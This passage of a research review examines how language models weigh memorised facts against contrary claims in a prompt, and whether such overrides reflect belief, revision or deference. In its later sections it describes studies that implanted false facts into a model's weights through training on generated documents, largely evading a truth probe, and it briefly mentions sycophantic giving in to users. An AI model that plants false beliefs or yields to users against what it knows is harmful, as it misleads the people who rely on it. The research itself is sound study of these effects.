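A network might also represent whether it recognises an entity, separately from any fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

They then used *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that split a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four entity types, some features were active almost exclusively on known entities and others on unknown ones. For example, a known-entity feature responds to the film title *12 Angry Men*, and an unknown-entity feature responds to "20 Angry Men". Both kinds of feature were clearest in the middle layers.

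Adding the unknown-entity feature to the representation made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions. Adding the known-entity feature could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-entity feature also reduced the extracting heads' attention to the name, even when the entity was well known. This suggests one way familiarity could affect whether text overrides memory. If the network doesn't recognise *Supercock*, its heads may extract less from the film's name, leaving less to compete with "David Nutter". But Ferrando and colleagues tested refusals and attention without any contrary text, so their experiments don't show whether the feature changes the outcome of a conflict.

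They also defined familiarity by what the model could recall, not by how often it had seen the entity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared a familiarity signal with popularity. The dataset has 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, spread evenly over ten levels of Polish Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. For each of 12 models, Brzezinka trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal state at the end of the question to estimate whether the entity is real.

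In all four model families, the probe could separate real entities from invented ones, but its score followed popularity closely only in some. The score's rank correlation with page views was 0.57 in Bielik-11B, a Polish model, but 0.09 in the largest Gemma model and 0.11 in the largest Qwen3 model. In those two models, the score seems to reflect whether a Polish writer exists, but not much about how well known the writer is.

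The most useful comparison involves models that received further training on Polish text:

| Original model | Correlation with page views | After further training on Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.102 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.193 | 0.359 |

Architecture and size stayed the same, so the additional training must have strengthened the signal. This fits the idea that exposure builds familiarity, but it isn't a controlled test, because the Polish versions may also differ in instruction tuning and nobody counted how often the new text mentioned each person.

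The probes have other weaknesses. Brzezinka trained them to separate the most popular entities from invented ones, which ties the score to popularity from the start. Part of the signal could also come from how a name looks. When comparing a random popular entity with a random invented one, a classifier given only the letters of their names correctly identified which was which about 79% of the time, compared with 86% to 93% for the probes on the largest models.

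Brzezinka changed the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B, which raised the model's refusal rate on well-known athletes from 24% to 100% and lowered it on obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero. The model then fluently made up biographies for the obscure and invented athletes. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models had a similar signal but never refused to answer. A network can therefore represent familiarity without using it to decide whether to answer, and it might also not use familiarity to decide whether to follow a text.

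A model can have a strong familiarity signal for an entity without being able to answer questions about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that a probe on Gemma-4 ranked a well-known Polish entity above an obscure one about 94% of the time, although the model correctly answered only 7% to 17% of the questions about the well-known ones. When a text makes a false claim about such an entity, the model may have no remembered answer that contradicts it. This may be one reason popularity predicts overrides only loosely.

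### How often a fact must appear to become linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted exposure directly. They studied when a network represents a relation *linearly*, which means that one simple formula turns every subject's representation into that of its answer:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the representation of a subject such as Miles Davis in a middle layer, o is the representation from which the network predicts "trumpet", and W and b are fixed for the whole relation. To test a formula, the researchers used it to edit the subject's representation and tried to make the network give another answer, such as "guitar". The share of successful edits measures how well the formula describes what the network does.

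Across 24 relations, this share correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. Its correlations with the separate counts of subjects and answers were lower (0.66 and 0.59), which is another reason to prefer pair counts. The share passed 90% at an average of about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Whether the appearances came early or late in training made little difference in the OLMo models.

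These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so a model may not need 1,000 pages about *Supercock* and Trikonis to represent that fact reliably. A formula the network learned from famous films might also work for an obscure one. Models can also recall facts from relations that fall below the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and edits succeeded in only 44% of cases, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples.

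Merullo and colleagues also used the relationship in reverse, estimating from measurements of linearity how often words appeared in a model's training text. These estimates could replace page views for models with public weights but private data. For answers alone, about 70% of the estimates for OLMo-7B were within a factor of ten of the true count. Some estimates for GPT-J were far off, such as 974,550 for the constellation Boötes, which had a true count of 2,817. Estimates of how often the subject and answer appeared together, which matters most for memory-context conflicts, were barely better than guessing the average.

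### Where the causal chain is incomplete

Frequent mentions of an entity in training can prevent text from overriding memory in this way only if they strengthen memory's contribution to the output and that contribution can change the answer when the two conflict. Interventions on attention heads establish the second condition well, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The evidence for the first is mostly correlational. Only Yu and colleagues connect the two in one experiment, and their evidence that frequency acts through a memory head comes from data on capital cities in a 1.4-billion-parameter model that is older than most current systems.

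A strong memory does not settle the outcome alone, because it has to outweigh the heads that copy from the text. How strongly those heads act presumably depends on the training text. Kim and colleagues' invented-world models recalled the facts with near certainty, yet they followed false biographies until their training text contained errors.

Those invented-world models would be good for testing the whole chain from exposure to behavior, because their designers already control how often each person appears in training. Researchers could measure how much each head adds to the remembered answer for frequent and rare people, then raise the contribution for a rare person to the level of a frequent person's. If the model then resisted false biographies of both equally often, differences in that contribution would explain the effect of exposure.

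Such a result would not necessarily apply to the models people use. Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues intervened on models without instruction tuning, and that tuning can greatly raise or lower override rates. The work on familiarity includes tuned models, but it measures refusals rather than overrides. Outside researchers also can't check whether the popularity gap in conversations with GPT-5.5 and Claude arises in the same way, because those models' weights are private.

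## What an override shows about what the model believed

The false sentence about *Supercock* doesn't change a model's weights, so in a new conversation without that sentence, the model will give its original answer. If naming David Nutter reflected a change in what the model believed, that change lasted for only one conversation.

Anyone who claims that a model believes something therefore has to say whether they mean the weights alone or the weights with a particular prompt. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, call the weights the model and the combination an *instance*. They had two models reason several times about the same uncertain case, continued each piece of reasoning several times, and asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. So two instances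 of one model can hold different views, although one instance's views still help predict the other's.

### Three readings of the same answer

Suppose one instance of the model names Trikonis closed-book and another names Nutter after reading the false sentence. The model may have had *no settled belief*. Trikonis was the most probable of many names, and a different wording of the question might have produced someone else. If so, closed-book answers should vary between attempts, and telling the model to ignore the text should not reliably bring Trikonis back. This lack of a settled belief should be most common for rare entities, since models recall fewer facts about them.

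Another possibility is *revision*, in which the model favoured Trikonis only weakly and the sentence outweighed its memory. If so, closed-book answers should be fairly consistent, and the false name should keep some of its influence even when the user asks for the model's own view. If more exposure strengthens the prior, it should also make revision rarer.

The third reading is *deference*. On this reading, the model took the question to be about the document and would still name Trikonis if asked what is true. The answer should then change depending on whether the request is about the document or the facts. Exposure should have little effect on whether the model reports the document's answer, but a large effect on whether it has its own answer to give when asked what is true.

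In *Three Regimes*, Claude and GPT-5.5 almost always repeated a bare false sentence about a famous entity, but rarely did so when told to use their own knowledge. Deference explains these results best. The lack of a settled belief can't explain every override of a rare fact either, because Kim and colleagues' models sometimes followed false biographies of little-known people even when they could recall the correct details.

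People also say things they don't believe when the situation calls for it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd as a sincere statement (Moore's paradox), but it makes sense if the speaker is reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on both situations. With reasoning switched on, the worksheet raised the models' acceptance of such sentences by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for sentences that made sense without it.

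When models judge someone else's words, they can therefore distinguish reading out a claim from vouching for it. This doesn't show that they make the same distinction in their own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that the models mostly applied a remembered rule about such sentences rather than working out what the speaker must believe.

### What would count as a belief

Revision and deference both assume that the model already believed something. Smolin and Wilder propose that attributing a belief to a model is useful if it helps predict what the model will do next, regardless of how the network works inside. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked about the same unknown in different ways, such as by requesting a probability, a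 decision or a bet.

They then inferred one number per case, z, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-no decision, the model of behaviour is

log-odds of "yes" = α + β · log-odds of z

where z is the degree of belief, α and β are constants for each prompt, and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. With invented values of 0 for α and 2 for β, a z of 0.6 gives "yes" 69% of the time and a z of 0.9 gives it 99% of the time.

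For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best of these models, a single request for a probability captured more than 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also treated equivalent choices differently, often requiring a higher probability when a choice was framed as a bet.

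By this standard, if the model names Trikonis once, that is weak evidence that it believes the answer. The evidence is stronger if that answer also predicts whether the model would bet on him or include *Supercock* in a list of his films. But the 16 prompts concerned uncertain outcomes, not remembered facts, and none contradicted the model.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues do study contradictions in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), but they define belief much more broadly, as any representation of a concept that forms inside the network in response to a prompt. If a prompt gives New York as the capital of France, the network can hold one "belief" for Paris and another for New York at the same time.

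To measure the strength of each, the researchers copied the network's internal states into a separate run in which the model had to describe them. They counted how often "Paris" or "New York" appeared in the descriptions and subtracted one share from the other. A positive difference means that the remembered answer is more prominent. The table gives the median for facts that the models answered correctly when nothing contradicted them:

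| Prompt | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in passing | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Stated, and told to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Stated, and told to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Stating the false answer affected the measure much more than just mentioning it, so the measure responds to more than the presence of a name. When a model gave the false answer, that answer was usually the more prominent one inside the network. Strengthening the answer the model hadn't chosen shifted its preference toward that answer in 67% to 85% of the factual cases. Any such shift counted as a success, even if the final answer stayed the same, so chance would be 50%.

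These results aren't enough to distinguish revision from deference, because the measure shows which answer is prominent, not which one the model accepts. The false answer becomes dominant internally as well as in the printed reply. That is consistent with revision, but a model about to write "New York" has to represent New York whether or not it treats the claim as true. The models also reasoned aloud before answering, and that reasoning could discuss both cities.

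There is a reasonable case against using the word "belief" here. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that models believe anything. Pretraining also rewards predicting text, whether or not it is true. The closed-book probabilities, the prompt and the answer are enough to describe an override completely, without mentioning belief.

The objection to saying that a model "believes" something is strongest for obscure entities. If a model names a different director each time it is asked about a film, saying that it believes one of those answers doesn't help predict its next one. For *The Dark Knight*, "believes" is a convenient summary of many consistent answers, and using it does no harm as long as nobody infers a belief from a single answer.

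### How much evidence stands behind an answer

Even a consistent answer doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate a belief's *content*, which is what it predicts now, from its *weight*, which is how many new observations it is worth. They studied coins with an unknown chance of landing heads. An observer who starts with no preference for any rate and has seen k heads in n tosses should give heads on the next toss a probability of

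p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

With a uniform prior, the estimated probability of heads is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51, because the second rests on more evidence.

The language models failed in the opposite way, responding differently to the same amount of evidence. Li and colleagues showed them either a list of 64 tosses or a summary of how many heads and tails the list contained. An ideal observer would treat these as equivalent. The researchers selected cases where a model's two estimates agreed to within 0.02 and added the same 16 new tosses to both.

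In four of the six models run locally, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. In the sixth, Qwen3-32B, it moved equally far after both, but only with one of the two ways of asking. Across nine models with up to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses had the influence of 20 to 53 tosses when listed and 9 to 151 when summarised. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones.

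The wording of the question also mattered. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B in a prompt that a source had reported a certain chance of heads. When they asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the results of new tosses didn't change the model's answer. It did revise its answer when they asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, giving the report as much weight as 54 tosses.

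Li and colleagues conclude that the models imperfectly recover how much evidence supports an answer by rereading the prompt, rather than keeping track of it. When reasoning models first wrote down the number of heads and tails, they gave 64 tosses in either form the weight of 58 to 67 tosses.

A model can assign the same probability to two closed-book answers even if one takes much less contrary context to override. For example, it might give Trikonis and Nolan a probability of 0.9 each, but stop giving Trikonis as the answer after one false sentence and Nolan only after five.

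The coin experiment can't show how often this happens with facts about films. Every belief in it came from the prompt or from direct changes to the network's internal state, and Li and colleagues leave the study of beliefs from training for later work. If a model recovers the weight of a belief by rereading text, it is unclear what it would reread for a fact stored only in its parameters.

The mathematics also differs. In the earlier toy calculation with two candidate directors, an ideal observer's log-odds already determine how it responds to any given sentence, so no separate measure of weight is needed. A language model may depart from that ideal, as these models did with coins. The only way to find out is to test how much contradiction it takes to change the model's answer.

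### Claims in the prompt and claims trained into the weights

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts and then applied this kind of pressure. They used 24 facts at four levels of plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Next came false but conceivable earlier events, then subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

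The researchers introduced each fact into Llama 3.3 70B in several ways. In one, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions that precede the conversation, and used the most effective one. In another, they trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They also tried directly editing specific associations in the weights, which worked poorly.

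They then measured *belief depth*, or how far a false fact behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. One of its three parts is *generality*, which is whether the model applies the fact in tasks that don't mention it. For the false fact that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked models to write smart-oven software and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted and the trained models used most of the false facts in tasks like these, though not the least plausible ones.

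The two methods differed in *robustness*. To test this, the researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should answer with what they really believed, asked them to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against the false fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact. The trained models mostly kept it unless it was very implausible, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of additional reasoning made almost no difference.

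The evidence from internal representations is less clear. An ordinary truth probe, trained on unrelated true and false statements, classified most of the false facts as true and the original facts as false, whether the false facts came from a prompt or from training. A stricter probe, which looked for any consistent difference from genuine knowledge, detected most of the false facts. It missed only the more plausible facts from document training, including all those about events after the training data ended. The ordinary probe would therefore have missed the difference that a few turns of argument revealed.

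Slocum and colleagues infer that a prompted model defers to the prompt without changing its underlying belief. In a further test that supports this inference, they told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. The model gave the false answer to direct questions but often dropped it when told to examine its reasoning, much like the other prompted models.

However, a model that had only weakly revised its belief would also abandon the claim under these challenges. "You have learned something false" is evidence against the claim, and "answer according to what you actually believe" changes the request. Abandoning the claim therefore rules out firm revision but not weak revision or deference.

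The paper's appendix gives more direct evidence about exposure. The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a false claim. Models typically adopted the claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and additional documents helped with the least plausible claims. Varying the documents hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the models' use of the claim in indirect tasks. Stating the claim clearly and consistently also helped, while attributing it to famous institutions made no difference.

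The model's prior mattered too. For each of the 24 facts, the researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure how probable the original model considered the false answer. On most measures, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well training implanted the facts. The model's own plausibility ratings were much weaker predictors.

Strong priors thus seem to resist change even when the model is trained on text that contradicts them. But as in ClashEval, nobody counted how often the original training text mentioned the subjects, so something other than exposure may have made the priors strong. Training on 2,000 documents in a short, concentrated run also isn't equivalent to training on 2,000 pages scattered through pretraining.

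A model can appear to hold two incompatible beliefs even without an override. One model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing the model on only one of these tasks would have missed the inconsistency.

### When the text is a user's belief

When a model's beliefs conflict with a user's, the model also has to keep track of what the user believes. If someone writes that they believe Nutter directed *The Dark Knight*, a model can disagree about the film and still acknowledge what the person believes. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tests whether ten open-weight models do this. The prompts have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is always yes, whether X is one of the 500 true statements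 or one of the 500 false ones.

When the user's wording was "believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false statements than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false statements. When the wording changed from "80% confident" to "100% confident", the five largest models' accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points.

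This is close to the reverse of an override, because the model's knowledge of the subject displaces what the prompt plainly says the user believes. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the responses mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, those responses were right about the user's belief 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the other responses.

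That comparison could reflect differences between the prompts, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For four expressions of positive belief, including "believe" and "think", average accuracy on false statements was 48%. It rose to 81% when the researchers forbade fact-checking and fell to 37% when they required it. The models could mostly recognise what the user believed, but they often answered as if asked whether the user was right.

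A model that keeps its original answer may therefore have misunderstood the request, and one that changes its answer may only be reporting what a document says. In their study of phrasing, Du and colleagues found that claims in the form "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least persuasive, which suggests that models treat a report of someone's belief as weaker support than a direct claim.

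Neither study separates rare entities from common ones, and Nguyen and Salim list pretraining exposure as a topic for future work. The closest evidence is the popularity gap in the *Three Regimes* conversations, but the user there cited a new source rather than expressing a personal belief.

Exposure might even have opposite effects in the two situations. A model trained on little text about *Supercock* should be easier to persuade that Nutter directed it. For the same reason, it should be less likely to correct the user, and so better at confirming that the user believes this. An experiment could test this by asking the same model both questions about famous and obscure films.

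### A test that separates the readings

Researchers can distinguish the readings with a set of prompts about the same film, but not with a single override. They could start with 100 famous films, 100 obscure ones and 100 fictitious ones. Each famous film would have a fictitious counterpart with the same year, country and genre, and the prompts would name the same false director for both. That director should have been working at the time, so that a model can't reject the claim from the dates alone.

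Next, the researchers would ask the model closed-book who directed each film, using five wordings four times each. They might call an answer settled if the model gave the same name in at least 18 of the 20 attempts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a similar filter to avoid mistaking ignorance for a tendency to give in to users. It requires the correct answer to be the most probable one and to recur reliably. Here a consistent wrong answer should also count, because a model can have a false belief.

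The model's stated confidence couldn't replace this filter. Models make more errors on less popular facts, but their confidence doesn't fall proportionately, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

The researchers would then present the false sentence 20 times under each of three requests: the question with no instruction, the question with "use only the document", and the question with "use your own knowledge". These invented results for three films show what each reading would look like:

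| Invented results, out of 20 attempts | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common closed-book name | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| False name, no instruction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| False name, "use only the document" | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| False name, "use your own knowledge" | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Closed-book name, "use your own knowledge" | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Best reading | No settled belief | Revision | Deference |

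Without an instruction to disregard the document, the results for the three films look almost the same. The closed-book answers set Film A apart, because the model never had a consistent answer about it. The model did have one for Film B, but the false sentence continues to influence the model after the user tells it to disregard the document. For Film C, the model returns to its original answer every time it gets that instruction.

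Film B's results could also mean that the model is bad at following the instruction. If the model returns to its own answer for nearly all the famous films, it can follow the instruction, and its failure on Film B needs another explanation. If it repeats the false name for those too, as DeepSeek V3 often did in *Three Regimes*, the test can't distinguish revision from deference in that model.

Comparing the groups would then show how exposure matters. In this second invented table, each film counts once, according to the model's most frequent answer:

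| Invented results, per 100 films | Settled closed-book answer | False name, no instruction | False name, "use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 92 | 95 | 4 |
| Obscure | 35 | 97 | 41 |
| Fictitious | 6 | 99 | 58 |

The fictitious films give two baselines. The model can't have learned who directed them, so its 6 settled answers show how often it guesses consistently, perhaps from the title. The 58 false names show how often it gives the document's answer when it hasn't learned one.

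The figure of 41 for obscure films could arise in two ways. If the model gives the false name for 5 of the 35 films with settled answers and for 36 of the 65 others, rarity matters mainly because the model often had no belief to begin with. If the split is 14 of 35 and 27 of 65, the model gives up even settled answers about obscure films far more often than answers about famous ones. That would be evidence that rare facts produce weaker beliefs that are easier to revise.

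To measure the weight of those beliefs, the researchers could take an obscure and a famous film with the same settled answer rate and contradict each with one, two, four and eight statements from different sources. If they reused one source, they couldn't separate the effect of more evidence from the effect of repetition. If the model changes its answer on the obscure film after one statement and on the famous film after four, the two beliefs had the same content but different weights. The researchers should repeat the test with another wording of the question, since wording changed the weights in the coin experiment. If both answers change after the first statement, they would need weaker contradictions, such as "might have directed", to find out which answer changes first.
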